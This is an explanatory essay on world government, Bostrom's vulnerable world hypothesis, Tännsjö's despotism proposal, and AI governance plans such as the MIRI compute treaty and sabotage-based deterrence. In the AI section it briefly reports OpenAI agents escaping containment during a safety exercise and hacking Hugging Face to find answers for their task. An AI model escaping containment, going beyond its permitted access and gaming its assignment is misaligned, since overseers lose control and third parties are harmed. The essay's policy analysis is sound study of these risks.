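# Would a powerful world government provoke the opposition that destabilises it?

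## What kind of world government is in question, and what would count as destabilising opposition?

A world government is a single political authority that can make binding decisions for all states and enforce them. None has ever existed, but the proposal is old. Its advocates include Dante, who in the early fourteenth century wanted a universal emperor to judge between quarrelling kings, and Albert Einstein, who after Hiroshima wanted a constitutional world authority with sole control of offensive weapons (*World Government*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). For a few years after Hiroshima, the idea was nearly respectable in politics. As late as 1950, a US Senate subcommittee was considering motions in favour of world federalism, according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (Craig, 2008). The Cold War largely ended this political interest, since neither superpower would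 give anyone else control of its nuclear weapons, and few scholars returned to the idea until the Cold War was over.

One current argument for a powerful world government is that it may be needed to control dangerous technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some future invention, possibly in AI, could make the devastation of civilisation very likely unless states police their citizens far more closely and some global power can overrule states. He leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers, but says the global power would not need to work by "only fully legitimate means". An objection at least as old as Kant is that such an authority would provoke revolt among the people it controls, and so produce the disorder it was supposed to prevent. People can easily argue past one another here, because "world government" covers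 arrangements that have little in common and "revolt" can mean anything from a tax strike to a nuclear war.

### From cooperation to a world state

The loosest arrangement is voluntary cooperation. Officials in different countries share information, align their rules and help one another with enforcement, but nobody can compel a government that declines. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, favours this form and calls it "collective organization and regulation without coercion".

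A treaty body requires more of its members. States agree to a rule, and a standing organisation checks whether they keep it and penalises violations, much as the World Trade Organization (WTO) does for trade. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, point out that such bodies are still far from being governments, because they do not try to monopolise force on any territory and need the consent of states for their design and major actions. Adding inspectors does not by itself change that; it depends on what happens when a state turns the inspectors away. Bostrom also describes an inspection regime, for a world in which nuclear weapons reward whoever strikes first, but his goes well beyond a treaty body, since no state may refuse the order to disarm and the global institution might keep its own nuclear arsenal in case one tries.

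In a federation, states keep control of most of their affairs and hand a defined part to a common authority, which can compel them within that part. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation with power over armaments. People often cite the European Union as the model, but its members have kept control of their own defence, the power at issue here. As Craig observes, the Union therefore had no means of stopping Britain from joining the Iraq war.

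Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, thinks that a completed version of the EU, extended across the globe, would be a world state. Wendt's test is whether a common power holds a monopoly on organised violence that its subjects accept as legitimate. Such a state could be quite loose, with national armies carrying out enforcement under contract, local control over local politics and culture, and no single person having the final say.

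One dominant state is hard to place on this scale. It may govern the rest of the world less than a federation would in ordinary times, but coerce it far more in an emergency, without consulting anyone. Bostrom says that a superpower able to impose a rescue plan on everyone else in a dire enough emergency would in theory be satisfactory as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned. Craig thinks Iraq settled the matter against the American version, a *Pax Americana*, because the invasion set off nationalist and tribal reactions regardless of any claims about superior institutions. One war is weak evidence for so general a conclusion, but it does show that a dominant state can provoke resistance too.

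The most centralised form of world government is a unitary world state, which the philosopher John Rawls described as a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally have. The international lawyer Richard Falk gave more exact minimum requirements: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party, complete disarmament of states, a world legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some centralised leadership.

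*Global governance* is the general name for any arrangement by which states solve common problems, including voluntary cooperation and consent-based treaty bodies. World government begins where an unwilling state can no longer refuse. An authority can have that power over a single subject. Bostrom argues for a power to settle the few disputes that could end in devastation, which gives no reason for world control over education. Proposals should therefore be judged by both how strongly the authority can coerce states and on how many subjects. An objection to a government that can coerce states on everything may not apply to one that can do so only on uranium.

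Public support seems to depend on the kind of world government proposed. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries and randomly varied the description of the proposal. With countries weighted equally, a majority rejected a world government when the question did not describe it. Large majorities favoured one described as democratic or as limited to global issues such as climate change, with the United States as the only exception. However, none of the descriptions mentioned surveillance or inspectors, so the survey offers little evidence of how people would view the authority that Bostrom's argument would require.

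### Two senses of legitimacy

Buchanan and Keohane distinguish two meanings of "legitimacy". An institution is legitimate in the *normative* sense if it has the right to rule, and in the *sociological* sense if people widely believe that it has that right. The sociological sense comes from Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber thought that people behave more steadily when they have this kind of faith in an order than when they act from self-interest or habit.

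An institution can have the right to rule without being widely believed to have it, and vice versa. Suppose a world inspectorate licenses laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. If it is fair, competent and properly set up, it has the right to do so even if most people think it is a front for a rival power. If it takes bribes and closes honest laboratories, it lacks that right even if the public goes on trusting it.

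Neither sense is the same as justice. Buchanan and Keohane argue that if people supported only fully just institutions, they would support hardly any, because they disagree about what justice requires and because progress towards it needs working institutions. People who accept an authority have a reason to follow its rules whatever they think of a particular rule, so a government can save its police for the few who do not accept it.

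Predictions about revolt depend on whether people believe a government is legitimate, so "legitimacy" without further qualification means that belief. It also matters who holds it. Wendt cites the American Confederacy as a case where force was legitimate in Weber's sense, although not everyone under it was recognised equally. A world authority could likewise have the loyalty of its soldiers and the largest states while a billion people regarded it as an occupier.

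### Five forms of opposition

Opposition is destabilising if it topples the authority, breaks it up or stops it from doing its job. The last is usually the easiest, though how easy depends on the job. An authority that limits carbon emissions can tolerate some cheating, since emissions take time to build up to dangerous levels and polluters can pay afterwards. An authority that exists to prevent the release of engineered plagues fails if even one is released.

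States may *balance*, which in international relations means resisting a power that threatens to become overwhelming. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024), an explainer from an American think tank, distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own forces, from external balancing, in which it finds allies. Balancing states could destabilise a world government without winning a war, by refusing an inspection or a disarmament order and making enforcement involve greater losses than the authority would accept. One state with a secure nuclear arsenal might manage that alone. A war would also count as destabilising, whoever won it, if it was the kind of war the authority existed to prevent. Angry speeches and larger defence budgets would not count as long as inspectors could still get in. Balancing requires states with their own forces, so it is a danger mainly while an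 authority is forming, or under a federation or a dominant state that leaves national armies in place.

Regions may secede or rebel. This would count as destabilising if the rebels could hold territory outside the authority's reach for long enough that someone could do the forbidden thing there. Bostrom argues that if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, even one state without adequate controls would be unacceptable, and the same would apply to one rebel province. Weapons that need large, visible factories would be harder to make in rebel territory, so a revolt in a poor province might be a tragedy without threatening the system. Rebels against a world government would also have no friendly country next door, which most rebels want. As Craig puts Kant's worry, they would have nowhere to hide and no outside support.

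Mass non-cooperation includes strikes, tax refusal, and millions of people leaving their monitoring devices at home. It becomes destabilising when more people refuse than the authority can punish or replace. A large march does not reach that point if everyone then returns to work and to the same checks. Protest can also work through national governments. Buchanan and Keohane note that demonstrators damaged the WTO directly by disrupting key meetings, and indirectly by making it politically harder for governments to support its policies. Writing after the Arab Spring, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that popular protest was becoming a more important way for autocracies to end, while coups accounted for a smaller share of the leaders who fell.

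Defection by officials and soldiers needs far fewer people. Svolik (2012) identifies two basic problems of dictatorship, the threat from the masses and the threat from the elites with whom the dictator rules. Such insiders overthrew more than two thirds of the dictators in office between 1946 and 2008 who lost power by unconstitutional means. A world authority could not remove this threat by arming itself more heavily, because the people who might defect would hold the weapons. Wendt finds the same problem in Hobbes's justification of the state as protection from one's neighbours, since the soldiers and police who provide that protection are themselves armed neighbours with no higher power over them.

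A coup would not necessarily destabilise the authority, though, because the system survives if new people take over the same offices and give the same orders. Defection destabilises the authority when it splits the forces, when the new rulers abandon the task, or when enough inspectors quietly start to ignore violations.

Attacks by small groups are the least likely form of opposition to bring down a world authority, but the most likely to defeat its purpose if sufficiently dangerous technology is available. They would be destabilising if they caused the catastrophe itself or destroyed something essential to enforcement, such as the monitoring network. Some of these attackers would exist under any form of government, including those Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. If one of them succeeds,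 the authority has failed to stop the attack but has not necessarily provoked it. The objection that world government breeds its own opposition therefore applies only to the additional attackers, those who would not have acted without the authority's surveillance and control.

### Resistance, collapse and injustice

Whether a world government would be resisted, whether it would fall and whether it would be unjust are different questions, and evidence on one is often poor evidence on the others. Nearly every government meets some resistance, so the claim that a world government would be resisted is almost certainly true but establishes little. The claim that it would fall, or fail at its task, is true only if one of the five forms of opposition reaches its threshold. Injustice is a moral matter, and a government can be thoroughly unjust without anyone being able to do anything about it.

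The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes an objection from injustice. Two of its main points are that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere, and that the government might turn totalitarian. Both may well be right, but neither implies collapse, and the lack of any exit might even help a bad government last. Rawls, following Kant, combined injustice and instability in one prediction, that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of civil strife. Only the fragile empire fits the objection that world government would undermine itself. A stable despotism would be worse in many ways, but it would refute the prediction that world government destabilises itself.

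Regimes that many of their subjects hate can survive for a long time. Wendt expects unequal political orders to be unstable in the end, but concedes that many of them endured, in part because people may put staying alive ahead of being recognised as equals. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world government is one possible type. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might even be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies allowed it to stop internal challengers from emerging.

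To say that a world government "would fall" could mean several things. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) compiled data on how autocratic regimes have broken down since 1946, and they show that estimates of how long these regimes last depend heavily on what counts as a breakdown. Treating every change of leader as the end of a regime underestimates the stability of autocracies by about 50 percent, because the same group often stays in power under a new leader. If only transitions to democracy are counted, survival is overestimated by 100 percent, since many autocracies are replaced by other autocracies. A world government could likewise lose its president, or even its constitution, and leave its subjects under much the same control.

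How long a world government would have to last also matters. Bostrom notes that a vulnerability can close again, for instance when someone invents an affordable defence. If that took thirty years, a government that collapsed after forty would still have done what its supporters wanted, however much people hated it. If no defence ever came, the government would have to last indefinitely, and a small yearly chance of collapse would add up to a large one.

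## Why do some argue that survival requires preventive policing and global authority?

The fullest case for such an authority is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people can draw balls but cannot put them back.

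Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Physicists did not know that a bomb would be so hard to make when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. To persuade many colleagues to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Governments might have closed physics departments, then confiscated glass and batteries, then raided homes for whatever was left. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon many cities and live under strict surveillance without electricity, while in his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

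The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That is the condition the world is in now, and it has three features:

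- *Limited preventive policing.* States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing an illegal act, even one that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose. Murder still happens in well-run countries.
- *Limited global governance.* No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- *Diverse motives.* Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation whatever it cost them.

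Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He sets the threshold below extinction because people might reasonably accept a great deal of surveillance to prevent lesser catastrophes. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

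### Four types of vulnerability

A *Type-1* vulnerability exists when a technology, such as "easy nukes", is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and cannot be deterred. That is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, and civilisation would be devastated if a few hundred of them each destroyed one city, even with no contact between them. A technology that is harder to use can also qualify if it does more damage. Civilisation would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but probably not if the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release.

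In a *Type-2a* vulnerability, the danger comes from a few powerful actors, usually states, with strong incentives to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, missile submarines helped keep the peace because they could survive an attack and retaliate. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever superpower struck first would have expected to destroy the other and escape fairly lightly. Mutual fear alone might then have started a war that neither government wanted. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligence could have the same structure if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

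*Type-2b* covers cases in which many people each do a little harm that adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius. No single driver or factory owner could cause this, but each would have an ordinary reason to contribute.

Finally, a *Type-0* vulnerability is a hidden risk that makes disaster the default result of a discovery, without anyone intending harm. Bostrom's example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment starts a process that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of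 lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom reserves this type for pure bad luck, where even perfectly coordinated decision-makers would have gone ahead because they mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

### Why restraint, better motives and deterrence are not enough

Stopping technological development would require ending almost all inventive activity worldwide. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers *differential technological development*, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Researchers could, for example, avoid making uranium easier to enrich while improving the detection of disease outbreaks. This can delay the danger, but it does not solve the problem if a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage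 however far technology advances.

A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each of *n* people has an independent probability *p* of publishing it, the probability that somebody does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. With 100 scientists and a 5 percent chance each, the chance that nobody publishes it is less than 1 percent. Other people could also discover it for themselves.

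How much better motives would help depends on the type of vulnerability. They would help most with Type-2a, where only a few governments need to change. A safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In the worst Type-1 cases, one remaining fanatic is enough to cause catastrophe, so even halving the apocalyptic residual would achieve little. For Type-2b, Bostrom imagines a harmful act that saves each person a fraction of their annual income, and guesses that a saving of under 1 percent might tempt half the world. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 percent to tempt them, this would avert disaster only if the saving fell between those two figures.

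Deterrence fails against Type-1 threats because the people who pose them are, by definition, those whom punishment would not deter even if they were certain to be caught. Governments can restrict dangerous materials, but not when the ingredients are as common as glass. Bostrom concludes that the only general remedies left are extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

### Which remedy for which danger

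| Type | Example | Who causes the devastation | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning people, by accident | More caution; neither policing nor global governance is a direct remedy |
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals and small groups | Preventive policing, plus global governance if any state refuses to police |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors, usually states | Global governance |
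| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people, each doing a little harm | Global governance, plus preventive policing if the harmful acts are hard to observe |

More domestic surveillance might even worsen Type-2a dangers. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

The case that requires both preventive policing and global authority is also the one most likely to provoke resistance. Suppose one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, and a well-governed democracy refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom says this country would be like a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, however admirable it was in other respects. A global authority would therefore have to force surveillance on people who had rejected it by constitutional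 means and would probably believe they were right.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI analyses the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can ask the wearer for an explanation or dispatch a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces unless an investigation needs them. Other people and programs monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of other ways a government could use the system.

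Bostrom says that if the annual cost fell to around $140 per person, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world output. He assumes this price rather than estimating what the system would cost at the time. For the 2019 population, the total would be a little over $1 trillion a year, which is under 1 percent if output is adjusted for price differences between countries and slightly over at market exchange rates. Bostrom thinks the system would probably pay for itself at that price by preventing ordinary crime. A smaller version might tag only people who gave particular cause for concern.

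Bostrom expects that people would accept preventive policing after seeing a few great cities destroyed, and that they might even support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. But he thinks that without evidence that obvious, the will to act may never appear. This is a problem for his argument, because some vulnerabilities might leave only hours or days between discovery and disaster, and a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. The authority would then have to build the system before the danger was visible, when the fewest people would consent to it.

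Bostrom proposes building the capacity for preventive policing in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He accepts that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of control ready for the wrong person to switch on, although he suggests that technical safeguards might reduce that risk. He sees similar problems of timing in international cooperation. The superpowers spent decades in fear of nuclear war and achieved only limited disarmament. Governments successfully dealt with damage to the ozone layer, but that was easier than persuading rivals to give up their main weapons.

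### What Bostrom says about legitimacy

Bostrom argues for two narrow capacities, one to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns and the other to settle international disputes that would otherwise end in devastation. In this context, he says that the global power need not use only fully legitimate means, and that one superpower could in theory impose a rescue plan on everyone else. He adds that a state with so large an advantage would already amount to a weak or latent form of global governance.

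These remarks concern only what follows from the vulnerable world hypothesis taken by itself. They do not recommend conquest, and Bostrom says in the same passage that legitimate methods may be attractive for other reasons. He does not specify which sense of legitimacy he means, though, and this matters a good deal for whether people would revolt. An authority could lack the moral right to rule and still prevent catastrophe, but if enough people believed that it lacked this right, they might make it unable to do its job. Bostrom lists weaker perceived legitimacy among the possible drawbacks of global governance, but does not examine whether it would lead to revolt.

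Before discussing the two remedies in detail, he explains that he will say almost nothing about such drawbacks, which he considers well known, and that this doesn't mean they are weak. He later mentions several, including despots protected from rebellion, an intolerant majority imposing its views on everyone, and a world government captured by a bad ideology with no rival left to show a better way. He sets these against benefits such as less crime and fewer wars. The paper gives no overall verdict. It concludes only that there is a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a real reason that others might outweigh, and that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He suggests that governments might sensibly begin with partial measures, such as background checks in some biological laboratories.

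### Tännsjö's route through despotism

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö is much less tentative. In a 2008 book, he proposed reaching global democracy gradually, by giving the United Nations an elected parliament while states transferred some of their forces to it. In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*, Tännsjö (2019) calls this plan naive and argues instead that a despotic world government should come first and that people should democratise it afterwards.

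Tännsjö's main reason is the *tragedy of the commons*, in which each user of a shared resource gains by overusing it, although all would be better off showing restraint. Each state does best when others cut their emissions and it does not, and politicians who want to stay in power have to put their own voters first. A world government could remove the problem by making laws for everyone. But states face a similar problem in setting one up, since none wants to give up its army before the others do. Tännsjö thinks gradual reform might overcome this over centuries, but that global warming doesn't allow that much time.

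He therefore hopes for a coup. The representatives on the UN Security Council would agree to take power, preferably with their governments' tacit support, and nobody would veto it. Tännsjö had the idea in 2018, when the council met at a country house in Sweden and he noticed that its members were "living ordinary persons". A few individuals can coordinate where nearly two hundred states cannot, and they are free to act for the common good. They would need the backing of a popular movement, but not of a majority. In surveys after the Arab Spring, 8 percent of Egyptians and 16 percent of Tunisians said they had joined the protests.

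Tännsjö argues that once the coup had succeeded, sovereign states would no longer exist, so they could not back out the way they can from a treaty. He also says that the new government would at first have no forces of its own and would rely on "mighty member states" to enforce its orders. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a state that still commands a powerful army can change its mind, whatever its legal status, and the new government would have no means of stopping it.

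Tännsjö's 2023 book *From Despotism to Democracy*, published in Swedish as *Från despoti till demokrati* (2024), extends the argument to nuclear war and global justice. By "despotic" he means that the world government would rule as the sovereign power, and by "enlightened" that it would find the means to deal with threats to humanity's existence. Democratic countries could still run their local affairs democratically. He calls such a government something to hope for but offers no plan for it, because successful revolutions nearly always take people by surprise. To those who say they would never live under despotism, he replies that most people already do, citing the V-Dem Institute's count of 72 percent of humanity living in autocracies in 2022. He adds that today's democracies all began as tyrannies founded on violence.

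Kant warned that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a "soulless despotism" would finally collapse into anarchy. Tännsjö answers that this may be true of some laws, in which case a world government should leave those matters alone. He considers Kant simply wrong about problems that only a global authority can solve. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about weak laws, but it does not address the prediction of collapse, because a global government could be needed to solve a problem and still not last.

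Tännsjö concedes much of Kant's prediction. He writes that a global despotism is "probably unstable", and expects it to offer democracy to win the legitimacy it needs. On this account, instability helps bring about democracy, although it could equally lead to a break-up. He also warned in 2019 that the government would fall into disrepute if it went beyond the problems caused by global warming, yet the government in his later book would also deal with war and justice. In *Précis av Från despoti till demokrati* (2025), a summary of the book, he accepts that even enlightened despotisms tend to become soulless in time, and that the attempt to set one up might end humanity.

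Two Swedish philosophers doubt that the plan would get that far. In *Några kritiska kommentarer på Torbjörn Tännsjös Från despoti till demokrati*, Andersson (2025) agrees that states are unlikely to solve global warming in time, but sees no argument that a global despotism is much more likely, given all that could go wrong in seizing every nuclear arsenal. In *Tännsjös recept för mänskligheten*, Bergström (2025) thinks the government might collapse into civil war, as Yugoslavia did. Tännsjö replies to both in *Svar till mina kommentatorer* (2025), repeating that a small group of conspirators can escape the tragedy of the commons. That may explain how the conspirators could agree with one another, but it doesn't explain why the world's armies would obey them.

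He also argues that waiting is dangerous. If the chance of nuclear war were 10 percent a year, war would be more likely than not within ten years (about 65 percent). The 10 percent is only an illustration, and it cannot show that a coup would be safer than waiting unless we also know how likely the coup is to start a nuclear war.

### Hanson's objections

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) objects that if Bostrom looks for new benefits of strong governance, someone should look equally hard for new dangers. Bostrom can accept this, since he never claimed to have weighed everything. But readers should then not assume that older debates have already identified the dangers to weigh against the benefits he describes.

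Hanson is also sceptical that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had seen no data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He later added a comparison by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who used an index of weapons' lethality and found that the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar. Bostrom's best reply is that a black ball could arrive without a prior trend. Records of conventional explosives would not have predicted the atomic bomb, and Type-2 vulnerabilities do not depend on small groups. But if past data cannot be strong evidence for or against the hypothesis, the strength of Bostrom's case depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

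Hanson worries more broadly that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers warn against designing rules around extreme cases, and it may be very hard to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that calls for more governance against one that calls for less. He adds that governments have handled extreme scenarios particularly badly, citing the policy response to fears about nanotechnology. The natural reply is to keep the authority's powers as narrow as the danger allows, as Bostrom's partial measures do. This works less well for the Panopticon, which has to monitor everything because nobody knows where the black ball will appear.

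### When the state is the danger

Other critics think that Bostrom and Tännsjö rely for protection on the institutions most likely to cause the disaster. States built the nuclear arsenals. When Szilard and Einstein warned the American government about the chain reaction, it responded by building the bomb and using it on cities. A government able to prevent a catastrophe might also not want to. If it could watch everyone, it might use that power to stay in office, and might even develop the plagues it was supposed to prevent. The philosopher Eva Erman, whom Tännsjö quotes, observes that despots have seldom if ever had the common good in mind when they took power. Bergström adds that a ruling elite might reject a solution that would hurt its own interests.

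Tännsjö replies that people have lived under despotisms for most of history, that some were much better than others, and that people who seized power to save humanity would probably do their best at first. But he admits that these despots would be unlikely to give up power voluntarily.

Bostrom has a better reply, because his theory already includes dangerous states. States are the usual source of Type-2a vulnerabilities, and his remedy is a power above them that can stop their wars and arms races. The objection is therefore strongest against increasing surveillance within states while leaving relations between them as they are. He could also say that if vaccines or protective equipment were good enough to stop an engineered plague, the plague would not be a Type-1 vulnerability. But that is true by definition, and gives no reason to think that real technologies will leave surveillance as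 the only defence.

In a note, Bostrom also considers what very bad people might do if they ran a global power. Today a ruler who set out to kill a large part of the population would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy. Those restraints would be much weaker if an AI police force could suppress any resistance and robots could replace the workers. Bostrom takes some comfort from the thought that such a ruler, secure in power and rich enough to support everyone, would also have less reason to kill. This assumes that the ruler cares only about security and wealth, which has not been true of every tyrant. The threat of revolt, which supporters of a global authority have reason to fear, now helps protect people from their governments.

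## How much global power would preventing an AI catastrophe take?

Preventing an AI catastrophe is easier than operating Bostrom's Panopticon, at least for now, because the technology and the equipment it needs can be identified. How much power prevention would take depends on the catastrophe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes three dangers: rivalry between states, terrorism, and loss of control over an AI system.

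A race between states or companies is dangerous because the fear of losing makes everyone in it more reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials in such a race might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of their own AI. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. The problem resembles Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario. There are few racers, so they mainly need a reliable way to check on one another.

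Misuse by small groups involves many more people. A terrorist who wants AI to help design a pathogen can use an existing model rather than train one. All they need is its *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies, so controls have to apply before publication and cover every developer whose models are good enough to be dangerous.

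Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Careful developers could cause this by accident, and one failure might be enough for a catastrophe, so an authority would have to restrain every capable developer worldwide, including those who believe their methods are safe. It would also have to act before a product is released, because rules that apply only at release would not cover accidents during testing. In an incident that became public in July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

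### Why large-scale training can be monitored

The most detailed plan for stopping all such developers is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. The treaty would limit *compute*, the processing power used in training, measured by the number of arithmetic operations. This is a substitute for limiting what a model can do, which nobody can reliably predict before training it. The substitute is reasonable, since Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests.

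Compute is also unusually easy to trace. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three firms make most of the special memory the chips need. China has its own supply chain, which is still developing, so the monitoring would be complete only if its government cooperated.

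Large AI data centres are hard to hide too. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, pointed out in Persuasion in June 2026 that they use as much power as small cities, and that the Federation of American Scientists had used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any site with 10,000 or more chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

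### The MIRI draft agreement

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide cap on compute, but Scher and colleagues work out in much more detail how governments would enforce it.

Within 120 days, each member state would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, but only in declared facilities that inspectors could enter. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the coalition.

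The limits on training have three levels. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would have to approve the run in writing. Below 10^22, training would be unrestricted. The ban is strict for its time, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about 3 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

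To check what the chips are doing, inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity use, or rerun a sample of the declared work. If they suspected a secret site, the country hosting it would have to let them in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. National governments would be responsible for punishing individual developers. A state that broke the rules might have to give up hardware or face sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A state could leave after a year's notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Others could still attack it if it started to build superintelligence.

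At first only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council, which could amend the agreement without a vote by the other members. A country such as Brazil could neither vote on the rules nor safely refuse them. It would live under something close to a world government on this one subject, even if it had never joined the agreement.

The two leaders, by contrast, would have an arms control treaty. The council can act only by consensus, even to inspect a suspected site, so either government could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies or the threat of force. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to run their own verification anyway, and mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each government permanently disable the other's chips.

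They admit that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence might give permanent power to between one and ten people. That argument assumes someone can make a superintelligence obey, which they think is unlikely any time soon. Their stronger argument is the risk of extinction, but people who consider that risk small will think that adopting the draft means giving up a great deal.

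### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that great powers would keep a promise to stop. Armed forces want many of the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and without verification or the threat of force each side would assume the other was cheating. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether that state kept control of its AI or lost it.

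The sabotage would escalate in steps. A rival would begin by spying on the developers, then secretly corrupt the training or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, first by hacking and then with missiles. The last step would be to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on these steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war, and to build data centres far from cities. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections, since a government that can show its data centre is harmless has less to fear.

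Terrorists are harder to deter, so the plan relies on denying them advanced chips. Sellers would need a licence for each transfer, officials would check that the chips' locations matched the records, and new firmware could shut a chip down if it entered a prohibited country. The great powers would keep their own chips and continue to compete.

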